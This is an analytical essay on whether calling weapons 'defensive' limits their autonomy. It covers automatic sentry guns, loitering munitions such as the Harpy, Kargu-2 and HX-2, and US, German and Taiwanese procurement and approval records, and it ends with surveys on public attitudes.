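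One way to avoid false alarms is to put the gun where everyone nearby is presumed hostile. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers took this approach in the DMZ, programming the robot to identify every person there as an enemy because the zone had no civilians. He accepts that this would be disastrous on the US-Mexico border, where very few people crossing are military threats. But the assumption isn't safe in Korea either. A South Korean farming village lies inside the DMZ, and North Korean soldiers have occasionally defected across it on foot. Velez-Green acknowledges that supervision wouldn't necessarily save the first person the robot shot by mistake, because an operator might only learn of the error from that shot.

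SIPRI reports a dispute over whether a sentry could lawfully fire at people by itself. Some argue that it never could, because it can't tell civilians from soldiers or weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Others argue that it could in a place such as the DMZ, where civilians are very unlikely to be present and the use of force would be proportionate, but this argument depends heavily on civilians continuing to stay away.

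Many borders are not in armed conflict, so stricter rules apply there. Guards may generally use lethal force only to protect life, and crossing the border isn't enough to justify it. *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, warns that autonomous weapons will spread to border control and policing, and argues that they would violate the right to life. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also cover an automatic sentry, even if it were labeled defensive.

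Political risk is easiest to see in South Korea. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, said the country "got a lot of bad press" over the idea of killer robots on its border. Velez-Green thinks neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode even if the robot had one. If he is right, politics may have changed only what officials said about the robot.

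In Israel, early statements suggest that the army saw human control as temporary. Human Rights Watch quoted a division commander as saying that the army would have to keep a man in the loop "at least in the initial phases of deployment". The army was still using operators nearly a decade later, but the commander didn't describe human control as a principle. The need to save labour would also have favoured automatic fire. The National reported that falling recruitment and a population less willing to risk soldiers' lives had helped create Israel's demand for remote weapons. Having operators fire the weapons from a protected room solved most of that problem without removing human control.

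Of the four explanations, fear of shooting the wrong person has the most direct support, because buyers reportedly gave it as their reason. Legal and political risk would make such a mistake more serious. Because most people approach a border slowly, there is usually time to ask an operator first.

### The Gaza towers on 7 October 2023

Israel had long thought its Gaza barrier impenetrable, according to AFP's *Snipers, drones, bulldozers* (2023). Hamas attacked at about 6:30 a.m. and began by disabling the equipment that let soldiers see and communicate. The Middle East Institute describes drones dropping explosives into the generators of communications towers and onto some of the remote-controlled guns, while snipers shot at cameras. Hamas also jammed communications from the army's headquarters in the area. *Hamas Drones Targeted IDF* (Yaron, 2023) describes a Hamas video in which a drone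 places an explosive on a remote-firing tower and a blast a few seconds later appears to disable it.

The drones were commercial models sold for as little as $6,500, and the fence had cost $1 billion, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* concluded that the army had relied too heavily on remote-controlled sensors and weapons. Rocket fire had also forced troops to take cover, which further limited what the army could see. Hamas chose which videos to publish, so the footage can't establish how many of the guns it disabled.

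An attacker can stop a remote sentry from firing by disabling any one of its camera, gun, power supply, communications link or operator. A guard on the spot can at least notice that a camera has failed and shoot back. Attacks by small drones were not new either, and *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that other wars should already have alerted Israel to the threat.

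The attack partly supports Velez-Green's warning about operators facing crossings at many points at once. A gun that could fire by itself might have kept working after losing its link or its operator. But it would have been useless without a camera, and a bomb on the gun would still have destroyed it. If it had kept firing without a link, nobody in the control room could have stopped it from shooting at Israeli soldiers counterattacking along the fence. Spare communications links, protection against drones and more troops nearby would have dealt with more of these weaknesses than autonomous fire.

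It is unclear whether Israel has let any border gun fire without authorisation since then, including in 2025 and 2026. Some of its machines predate the attack, so they were not a response to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reported on such guns almost a year earlier. The Jaguar, a six-wheeled robot with a machine gun that patrols the Gaza boundary, also predates the attack. The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* describes how it drives itself over rough ground and can recharge automatically. The army expected it to free a battalion from guard duty. A report that calls such a robot autonomous may mean only that it drives itself, which does not show who fires the gun.

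## Are loitering munitions treated as defensive weapons?

Mostly not. Manufacturers sell loitering munitions as strike weapons, and the German army is adding them to its artillery. The defensive label appears when governments explain why they need them: to hold NATO's eastern flank, to help Taiwan resist an invasion or to protect soldiers in a fight. Those reasons may be sincere, but they don't change what the munition can do. (Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, are a separate case.)

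### From launch to dive

Before launch, the crew gives the munition a route and an area to circle over. Some munitions also need a target profile, such as a set of radar frequencies. The munition flies to the area and circles while searching with its sensors. Once it has a target, it dives and explodes on impact. Unlike the crew of an ordinary guided missile, who usually know what they are firing at, the crew of a loitering munition may know only that a radar or a tank is probably somewhere in the area.

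Loitering munitions differ most in whether a person or the weapon picks the target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and early 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy compares the radar signals it receives with frequency bands that the crew chose in advance. If a signal matches, the Harpy can home in on the radar without anyone's approval. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes circling. It can stay in the air for nine hours.

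IAI's later Harop has a camera and an infrared sensor. Its operator watches the video, selects a target and orders the attack. The operator can also call off the attack and try again with the same munition. The American Switchblade 300, which a soldier can carry, also relies on an operator, who points the camera at a target. The onboard computer flies the munition and follows the target if it moves.

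IAI (2025) advertises the Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". It markets the Harpy to armed forces planning strikes on an enemy's "defensive systems" and promises "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace". So the munition with the most freedom to choose its own targets is one that its maker openly sells for attack. It probably has this freedom because few things on land resemble a military radar transmitting on a known frequency, whereas a camera-guided munition has to tell a tank from a tractor. However, Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any military has used the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

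Newer models can combine both approaches. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes a smaller munition that has a radar seeker and cameras and is capable of "automatic search and engagement". Janes quoted IAI as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment". The two descriptions are compatible if the munition is operator-supervised.

### How many can pick their own targets?

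Bode and Watts examined 24 loitering munitions, including some that never entered service, and found that at least 16 states had acquired models on their list. They relied on public sources, preferring manufacturers and defence ministries to the press, and native speakers helped with the Russian and Chinese ones. They published the data separately in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023). They identified the main target as radars for three of the munitions, tanks and other armoured vehicles for nine, and soldiers and unarmoured vehicles for twelve.

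All 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts examined seem to have some automated navigation. Manufacturers advertise most of them as requiring a human to approve each strike, and most reportedly let the operator abort a strike. But at least eight appear to have software that recognises targets. Bode and Watts conclude that human approval is a widely accepted principle, but that the munitions appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without it.

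The range of targets has widened, much as it did for air-defence weapons. The Harpy targeted radars, but 14 of the 24 munitions can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. In a 2023 article for the ICRC, Bode and Watts add that Russia's Lancet-3 can attack some objects that may not be military objectives by nature. A truck, for example, may be carrying ammunition or civilian goods.

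Bode and Watts also worry about how far these weapons can search and for how long. The Turkish Kargu-2 has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for 30 minutes, and the Polish Warmate has a range of 30 kilometres and can fly for an hour. The Warmate can therefore reach an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, nine times the Kargu-2's area of about 310. The larger the area, the harder it is to know what else in it might fit the target profile.

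This argument is much stronger for a munition like the Harpy than for one like the Harop, whose operator sees the target before attacking and may know more about it than a gunner firing an ordinary shell. This catalogue, like Bode and Watts's earlier one of air-defence systems, is a better guide to what the weapons can do than to how armies use them.

They propose limits on area, duration, surroundings and types of target, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. None of these measures depends on whether the user is attacking or defending.

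### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about a loitering munition attacking people autonomously comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, launched an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. A UN panel of experts (2021) reported that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

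The panel clearly believed that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and could attack without a link to its operator, and it listed Turkey's transfer of the munition as a breach of the arms embargo. But its account doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose and killed anyone by itself. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any given attack, and the passage doesn't identify a particular strike or victim. The panel does mention "significant casualties", but in context the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems. Attacking without a link could mean picking out a target from camera images or flying to coordinates that a person had entered. According to Bode and Watts, a 2018 video by the manufacturer, STM, advertised the second kind of attack.

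STM's chief executive said in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. The company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the panel's report, but afterwards it described strikes as fully under the operator's control. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than the machine. If so, bad publicity led the company to describe the munition differently but didn't make it less autonomous.

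The defensive label is hard to apply to this case. The Tripoli government was breaking out of its own capital, which is defensive in one sense, but it used these weapons against retreating troops.

### What happens when the link fails?

An operator can approve or abort a strike only while the data link works, and armies at war try hard to jam these links. They also shoot down many munitions. Ukraine's general staff said that Russia used 7,947 Lancet and Molniya munitions between 29 October and 4 November 2026 and that Ukrainian forces stopped 7,225 of them, according to the German defence news site hartpunkt (*Abschussquote von Loitering Munition*, 2026). On those figures, Russia launched about 11 munitions for each one that got through. If each needs its own operator and a clear signal, an army has good reason to want software that can take over some of the operator's work.

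One partial solution is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. The operator selects a tank on the video, the software locks onto its image, and the munition keeps going if the signal drops. Bode and Watts cite a Warmate brochure offering a "fully autonomous attack mode" on targets already selected, which sounds like terminal guidance. Nobody can call off such an attack once the link is gone, even if a bus pulls up next to the tank. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because a person chose the tank.

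If the tank disappears into a wood and the munition starts looking for another one, the munition is choosing its own target. This may require only a small software change, and an outside observer could have trouble telling the difference. When the German company Helsing unveiled its HX-2 munition in December 2024, it said the HX-2 could search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, and that a human would stay in or on the loop for critical decisions. Re-identifying a target suggests finding the same tank again, but searching for one could mean finding a new tank, and a human "on the loop" may only be supervising.

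The war in Ukraine is a useful test of whether the defensive label limits autonomy, because both sides use loitering munitions and one of them is defending its own territory against an invasion. Ukraine has used Switchblades, among others, and Russia has used Lancets. Both armies face jamming and heavy losses, so both have reasons to automate more of the attack. A defender may have stronger reasons if it has fewer soldiers. There is no clear public evidence that Ukraine keeps tighter human control over its munitions because it is using them defensively.

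Some weapons that the press calls kamikaze drones don't search for targets. The version of Iran's Shahed-136 that Bode and Watts describe flies to coordinates and can't hit a moving target. Iran used Shahed-family drones in the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, but an attack by a drone that flies to coordinates isn't evidence that a machine selected the target.

### How do governments justify them?

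Governments often describe strikes on air defences as protection for their own aircraft, but the munitions used in these strikes can also kill troops. DefenseMirror reports that an Israeli Harop destroyed a Syrian air-defence system in May 2018, and that Azerbaijan had used Harops in 2016 against a command post and buses carrying Armenian soldiers.

In May 2025, India's government defended its strikes on air-defence radars in Pakistan, including at Lahore, as a response to Pakistani drones and missiles aimed at Indian military sites. Pakistan's military identified the Indian drones as Harops, a type of loitering munition. India's defensive justification was a legal and political claim about the strikes, and it did not limit the Harop's ability to strike first.

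Taiwan is the clearest case in which the label affects a sale. The Taiwan Relations Act, a 1979 US law, provides for supplying the island with "arms of a defensive character". In June 2024 the US government notified Congress of possible sales to Taiwan of up to 720 Switchblade 300s and 291 Altius munitions. A Switchblade easily fits the Act's description when it is carried by troops defending a beach. But according to Bode and Watts, American special forces reportedly used the same model in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and the US Army buys the larger Switchblade 600 under a programme called Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance. The weapon is defensive in this case because of Taiwan's situation.

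Small loitering munitions can also protect troops, because an infantry platoon under fire can use one instead of waiting for artillery or an aircraft. This is a good reason to buy them, but it applies equally whether the platoon is defending a village or trying to capture it.

### Germany's purchases for Lithuania

Reports of Germany's purchase of loitering munitions rarely describe the weapons as defensive, even though the first German unit due to have them has a defensive role. That unit is an armoured brigade of about 5,000 troops, which Germany is permanently stationing in Lithuania to deter a Russian attack. Arab News calls the weapons strike drones in its headline, *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026). IMI (2026), a German group critical of the military, called them the first explicit attack drones that the armed forces had planned to buy, and complained that the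 public was arguing about whether they worked instead of whether Germany should have them.

On 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved first orders of about €270 million each from two German companies, Helsing and Stark. According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, the orders cover 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2 loitering munitions and 2,200 of Stark's Virtus. That works out to roughly €63,000 per HX-2 and €123,000 per Virtus, though the contracts may include other equipment.

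The committee tightened the defence ministry's original plan, which would have let the contracts grow to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark (DroneXL, 2026). It removed those ceilings and added reporting requirements. Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that the committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required new parliamentary approval for anything more. The government can also withdraw if a munition fails to qualify, according to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*.

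These constraints concern money and reliability. In the published accounts, they don't limit what the munitions may attack, how far beyond the border they may fly or what their software may do. The ministry also had practical reasons for using three manufacturers. It wanted a backup in case one failed, and a mix of capabilities that would give commanders more options against a possible adversary. Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned* reports that the third manufacturer, Rheinmetall, announced a €300 million contract for its FV-014 munition, with deliveries from the first half of 2027.

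The contracts may make it easier to add autonomy later. Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) describes an "innovation clause" meant to keep the technology current for years. An update might improve the battery or let the munition do more on its own after losing its link, and the brigade's mission would be just as defensive in either case.

In current official descriptions, an operator decides whether to attack. *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026), an article on the Bundeswehr's website, describes a munition that flies to its area, circles there and shows targets to the operator. Spartanat's account of an earlier German trial describes munitions that circle until they receive a target and an attack command over a data link. On 22 November 2026, German troops near the Belarusian border flew munitions with inert warheads into tanks,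 according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). The army's chief, Christian Freuding, called such munitions indispensable for modern warfare.

Germany decided to buy loitering munitions only in 2025, after years of controversy. Domestic politics therefore seems to have delayed the whole category, a stronger effect than the defensive label has had on it. According to UNITED24 Media, the army now plans to put a battery of loitering munitions in every artillery battalion at brigade and division level, with longer-range strike weapons at corps level. The army will be able to use these munitions, like other artillery, in defence or attack.

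Low hit rates could create pressure for more autonomy. Hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that the German armed forces apparently expect at least 25% of the munitions to hit their targets in combat. If each munition has a 25% chance of hitting, independent of the others, a crew needs eight for a 90% chance of hitting one tank at least once. A brigade facing 50 tanks would then need 400 munitions, and it might not have enough operators to guide them all in time.

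### One munition, two uses

Suppose a brigade has HX-2 loitering munitions 30 kilometres behind its own border. They have a range of 100 kilometres, according to Army Recognition. The brigade could use them against an invading armoured column 10 kilometres inside its own territory, or against an air-defence radar 40 kilometres inside the neighbouring country.

| | Invading column | Radar in another country |
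|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target | 20 km | 70 km |
| Flight time at top speed | About 5 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Area to circle over | The brigade's own territory | The neighbour's territory |
| What the operator looks for | Tanks | A radar vehicle |
| Airframe, motor and camera | The same | The same |
| Software that steers the dive | The same | The same |

To attack a radar instead of a tank with the same loitering munition, the crew enters different coordinates and looks for a different vehicle. Software that recognises targets by itself also needs a profile for each type, but a crew might load both before every flight. A military might choose another warhead for the radar, although one that can damage a tank would probably wreck a radar too. None of these differences makes the munition defensive against one target and offensive against the other, so the label describes its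 use rather than its design.

A strike on a neighbour's radar could be lawful self-defence if the neighbour had attacked first, or it could be the opening move of an invasion. The munition would work the same way in either case.

A Harpy would be a partial exception, because it can't home in on a tank that isn't transmitting. But it could attack a radar travelling with the invading column, so its hardware limits it to transmitting targets without limiting whose territory it can hit them in.

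Striking the radar, the more offensive use, may require more autonomy. Over 70 kilometres, hills and the curve of the Earth are more likely to block a radio signal, and the munition spends longer within range of enemy jammers. A commander might therefore rely on an operator to attack the column and on software to attack the radar. Distance and jamming would be enough to explain that difference, even if the defensive label had no effect.

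American rules could treat loitering munitions differently depending on their use, but only if the munitions chose their own targets. A supervised munition protecting a staffed base from a sudden armoured assault might be exempt from senior review, while one sent to hunt radars normally wouldn't be.

A government could build the defensive label into the weapon by buying munitions with a range of 10 kilometres and keeping them 30 kilometres from the border, or by installing software that rejects coordinates in another country. Crews could move the launchers and engineers could remove the software lock, but either step would at least require a deliberate decision. Germany has instead chosen a munition with a longer range. STARK (2026) gives its Virtus a range of more than 130 kilometres and up to 90 minutes in the air, so from 30 kilometres behind the border it could reach about 100 kilometres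 into a neighbouring country.

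## What do procurement records show about the label?

In public records, "defensive" mostly appears as a reason to buy a weapon, sell it or approve it faster, and rarely as a limit on what the weapon may do. American counter-drone weapons are the best case to study because the Pentagon published a good deal in 2025 and 2026 about how it approves them. It was also trying to buy attack drones faster in those years, so the two labels can be compared.

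### What each kind of record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Budget justification | How many weapons a service wants, at what price, and its stated reason | How the weapon chooses targets |
| Requirements document | What the weapon must do, and sometimes what it must not do | Which settings crews use in the field |
| Contract notice | The supplier, the price and the delivery dates | Why the buyer chose this design |
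| Export notice | What one government may sell another, and the official reason | How the recipient will use it |

Requirements documents could provide the strongest evidence that the label constrains autonomy. If an army required that a turret never fire at crewed aircraft, and gave the turret's defensive role as the reason, the label would have led to a technical limit. A budget request for "base defence" turrets is much weaker evidence, because the army could take the same turrets on an invasion.

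Secrecy makes these records harder to use. The Pentagon classified its 2024 strategy against drones and published only a fact sheet, according to Air University's *Austin Signs New Strategy for Countering Effects of Unmanned Systems*. Since June 2026, one Pentagon manager has had the power to classify information about most of the department's drones and counter-drone weapons. A secret requirement might therefore limit a weapon in ways no public document mentions, but outsiders can't check whether a weapon that officials call defensive has any such limit.

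### How American drone defence expanded

Until recently, calling counter-drone weapons defensive did little to get them through the Pentagon's own approvals. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General sent senior officials a partly redacted warning, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). It concluded, among other things, that a large share of military installations had no approval to use counter-drone systems, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Officials in the same service also disagreed about what the rules allowed. A spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work, replied that some of the information was 18 months old and didn't reflect the task force's recent efforts.

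By then Hegseth had loosened the rules for using these weapons inside the United States, replacing about ten older memos with a single policy on 8 December 2025. The Pentagon's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes the main change as "expanding the defensive perimeter". Commanders may now act against drones beyond the fence of their base and consider every available type of counter-drone system. The Pentagon deliberately avoided setting detailed criteria for when to engage.

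The policy also widened what counts as a threat, while officials kept the word "defensive". Unauthorised surveillance of a protected site now counts by itself, and commanders judge threats by the "totality of circumstances", according to the Department of War. Shooting down a drone that is only filming a base may protect military secrets, but it doesn't stop an attack already under way, so the action is defensive in posture rather than in function.

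Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own installations. Those procedures could strictly limit automatic fire or targets, and the public fact sheet would not show those limits.

An incident in Texas two months later illustrates the risk. On 9 February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss, an army base on the Mexican border, fired a 20-kilowatt military laser at what they thought were drug cartels' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Nobody had coordinated the operation with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The account doesn't suggest that the laser picked its own targets. People made the mistake, as they did in most of the air-defence accidents, and the weapon's protective purpose didn't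 prevent it.

Aviation safety has been a firmer constraint than the label. In November 2026, a senior FAA official said the agency had approved more than 1,000 "coordinations" with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security on counter-drone deployments (Shepardson, 2026, *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats*). Several departments had just signed an agreement to evaluate such systems and deploy them quickly and safely. The FAA wants to test each system before a federal agency uses it. This testing is a check on defensive weapons, but it exists because airliners share airspace with drones, and it would apply equally to a weapon with another label.

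The label also appears in criminal charging policy. In June 2026 the acting attorney general sent federal prosecutors the Department of Justice's *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Prosecutors might need such a policy partly because finding a drone can involve tracking its radio signals or its controller's, which may conflict with federal surveillance laws.

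### What the September 2026 memo changed

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 went further by changing how officials approve counter-drone weapons before use. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and they may give temporary or conditional approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which reproduces the department's announcement, describes changes to four kinds of approval.

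| Approval | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run on military networks | One process for the whole department, taking days or weeks instead of months | The fast process is for tested and validated systems |
| Use of radio frequencies | Officials review the process and recommend ways to speed it up | Users still need approval |
| Weapons safety review | No repeat review for the same system, configuration and use | A new review if a material change creates a new risk |
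| Legal review | Usually complete within 10 days of lawyers receiving the necessary information | Lawyers still carry out every required review |

If an official doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office. An official who refuses a request must send Task Force 401 a written reason. According to the announcement, the memo doesn't change the existing rules for using counter-drone systems in operations, permit anyone to break the law, or allow compromises on safety.

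None of the four approvals concerns autonomy. The announcement doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 or senior review, so a turret that needed senior review before the memo presumably still needs it. The general instruction to treat delay as a risk might still apply to the officials who conduct those reviews, since it covers "approval authorities" without specifying which ones.

The memo probably matters more for weapons that are exempt from senior review. These weapons, such as a supervised turret at a staffed airbase, rely on ordinary testing, safety and legal checks. Hegseth has given lawyers a short deadline and told safety officials to reuse earlier work. Neither step is unreasonable alone. If the army has already tested a gun at one base, the air force learns little from repeating the test at another. But the defensive exemption and the faster approvals apply to the same weapons, and together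 they leave less time for someone to notice a problem with automatic fire.

A lot depends on what counts as a "material change". Suppose a turret has always waited for an operator's approval, and a software update lets it fire under supervision instead. The hardware and ammunition are the same, but nobody has to look at each target before the turret fires. A careful safety official would call this a new configuration with a new risk, while another might decide that it is the same turret doing the same job. The announcement doesn't settle the question, but it does set a modest limit by allowing a safety review to be reused only for the same use. A commander who wanted to point the turret at people could hardly rely on a review that covered only drones.

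Hegseth reissued the memo on 5 November as a "corrected copy". Vincent reports that it told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. A safety review already records how a weapon might hurt someone, but the danger of leaving a base undefended may not appear anywhere, so recording it makes the comparison fairer. However, the task force's job is to get counter-drone weapons into use, and an official who approves a doubtful weapon doesn't have to send it a similar explanation. This makes approval the easier choice.

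The corrections concerned lawyers. The September version gave a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating legal support for drone and counter-drone programmes. Hegseth removed that official from the memo, along with a line about their helping to coordinate a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. This affects who handles the paperwork but doesn't abolish the legal review. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change.

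The task force also has a large part in safety reviews. The September version, as Vincent quotes it, makes the task force a repository for technical data, "common hazard assessments" and approved safety measures. Shared assessments could improve reviews by showing one service what went wrong in another. They could also spread a mistake if every service relies on the same assessment without repeating the work.

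The DoW Office of Inspector General may eventually establish which of these happened. In April 2026 it opened its *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which covers how the services test, buy and use counter-drone systems under the task force's guidance.

### Attack drones got similar treatment

These faster approvals don't seem to result from the defensive label, because attack drones don't appear to face slower ones. More than a year before the counter-drone memo, Hegseth issued the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), which withdrew two earlier policies on buying small drones and gave more authority to combat units. He wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026 and frontline troops to be able to modify them within 24 hours. Colonels and navy captains could buy and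 test drones themselves, including 3D-printed prototypes, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*.

In 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth wrote, "Lethality will not be hindered by self-imposed restrictions." In 2026 he wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". He used nearly the same sentence to speed up purchases of both kinds of weapon, which suggests that he wanted faster purchases in general and chose whichever justification fitted the weapon.

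The 2025 changes included one distinction that bears on autonomy, between lethal and non-lethal drones. Commanders could test autonomous drones in controlled environments without the usual approvals, but only if the drones were non-lethal. An unarmed scout intended for offensive operations would therefore qualify.

In a later reorganisation, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo of 29 June, put "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" under one manager, who reports to the deputy secretary. The portfolio has eight categories, including small and medium-sized drones, robotic boats, ground robots, swarming software and counter-drone systems, but leaves out existing major weapons programmes. The head of Task Force 401 oversees the counter-drone category, but the memo sets no separate standards for it.

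The manager decides when programmes may move to the next stage, sets their safety certification standards and judges when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also stop the fielding of any system in the portfolio, as far as the law allows. One office is therefore responsible both for fielding these weapons quickly and for halting them if they are unsafe. The manager has no authority over how the military uses them in operations.

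The memo leaves responsibility for policy, including autonomy policy, with the Under Secretary for Policy, who must coordinate with the manager on policy for uncrewed systems. It also creates an executive board to advise the manager. The deputy secretary, who can waive a senior review, chairs the board. Its named members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two of the three under secretaries who take part in senior reviews (the Under Secretary for Policy is the exception). Most of the people who would question an autonomous weapon therefore also advise the office that is trying to field it, although the board and senior review remain separate.

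Task Force 401 has built an online marketplace where units can find and buy counter-drone equipment, according to the Department of War. It also signed a licence for a common command system to connect that equipment. The connection could matter as much for autonomy as the weapons themselves, because a gun that needs an operator today might later receive targets from software on the shared network, with no change to its defensive label.

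### Arms "of a defensive character" for Taiwan

The Taiwan Relations Act doesn't define "arms of a defensive character". The president and Congress decide what Taiwan needs, and over the years they seem to have broadened the phrase's meaning to fit their decisions.

In 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration refused to sell Taiwan an advanced fighter, saying the island had no military need for one. Ten years later George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters and announced it during his re-election campaign, at the Texas factory that built them. The Taiwan Relations Act was the same in both years. China's air force and American politics were both changing, and either change explains the different decisions better than the word "defensive" in the Act.

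Range doesn't seem to be a firm limit on what counts as defensive either. In October 2020 the US government notified Congress of a possible sale to Taiwan of mobile rocket launchers with 64 ATACMS missiles, which can fly about 300 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so some of those missiles could hit ports and airfields on the Chinese mainland. Striking an invasion fleet in port could be part of a defence of Taiwan, but the same reasoning would make almost any weapon defensive for a country that expects an invasion.

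American notices of these sales often state that the sale will help the buyer maintain "a credible defensive capability". The phrase describes the purpose of the sale and doesn't restrict the weapon's software or require an operator to approve each shot. For instance, the human role in using the Altius drones in the possible 2024 sale depends on the drones' settings and Taiwan's own rules.

The Act may still have discouraged some requests. Taiwanese officials might not ask for a long-range bomber that they expect Washington to refuse, and export notices wouldn't show a request that was never made. Attributing this to the label would require a record of an official who considered a weapon and dropped it because it wasn't defensive enough. The 1982 fighter refusal is the obvious case to check, but the official reason for it was lack of need.

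### When AI companies use the label

The label can also determine whether a deal fits the internal rules of a company that supplies software rather than weapons. In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on counter-drone systems. They planned to use OpenAI's models to process information quickly and help operators understand what was happening around them. OpenAI's policies prohibited customers from using its services to develop weapons, and the company presented the work as protecting people from drones.

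In this case the label did set a boundary, because the announced work was for drone defence and not for attack drones. The label also made it easier for OpenAI to explain how the deal with an arms manufacturer fitted a rule against weapons development. But the boundary limited what the software was for, not how much a counter-drone system could do without a person. Software that helps an operator identify a drone also does much of the processing that an automatic gun would need.

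The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, another AI company, began over a limit on autonomy itself. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes the dispute as a conflict between civilian rules for AI and a state's demand to control its own security policy.

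Reports that missile defence was offered as an exception are hard to confirm. If they are right, the label would have worked in a software contract much as it does in the American directive, by letting a defensive weapon do what other weapons may not. How much the exception allowed would depend heavily on its wording. An exception for "missile defence" might cover only software that tracks incoming missiles, or it might also cover software that decides to fire, which could fire on aircraft it had mistaken for missiles.

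### Does a protective purpose make people more willing?

Governments and companies have an incentive to call a weapon defensive if the public minds defensive weapons less. In one of the first experiments on this, Horowitz asked some Americans for their opinion of autonomous weapons without further information, while others first read about circumstances such as a threat to American troops. *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Carpenter 2016) reports that 48% of those given no further information opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

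*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys about AI, reports that 61% of people in the experiment supported the weapons when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Support was 41% when they were described as offensive and no more effective. Some of this 20-point difference presumably came from the claim that the weapons worked better, so the protective purpose alone may have had a smaller effect. Support for the offensive version was also about the same as with no framing, which suggests that the word "offensive" didn't put many people off.

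Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a representative cross-section of Americans. This adds some uncertainty, though he took some reassurance from the similarity between his unframed results and those of an earlier survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

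Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience". Horowitz thought it was too early to conclude this from polls, since opinions changed with context. Carpenter disagreed, replying that he had shown respondents only the advantages of autonomous weapons. She argued that opposition might have risen if he had described machines killing civilians or going out of control. She also wrote that 50% remained strongly opposed even after reading favourable scenarios. That figure and the 61% in favour can't both describe the same group, so they probably come from different versions of the experiment.

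Horowitz answered that real debates always involve framing, because most people know little about autonomous weapons and governments choose how to describe them. He agreed that a version in which the weapons performed worse would probably have increased opposition. Carpenter seems right that a one-sided experiment can't measure a nation's conscience. But Horowitz's design is more useful for the narrower question of why officials use the label, because it tests the kind of description they give. Carpenter's own survey supports this, since she found that most supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to protect their country's forces and equipment, and few mentioned sparing civilians.

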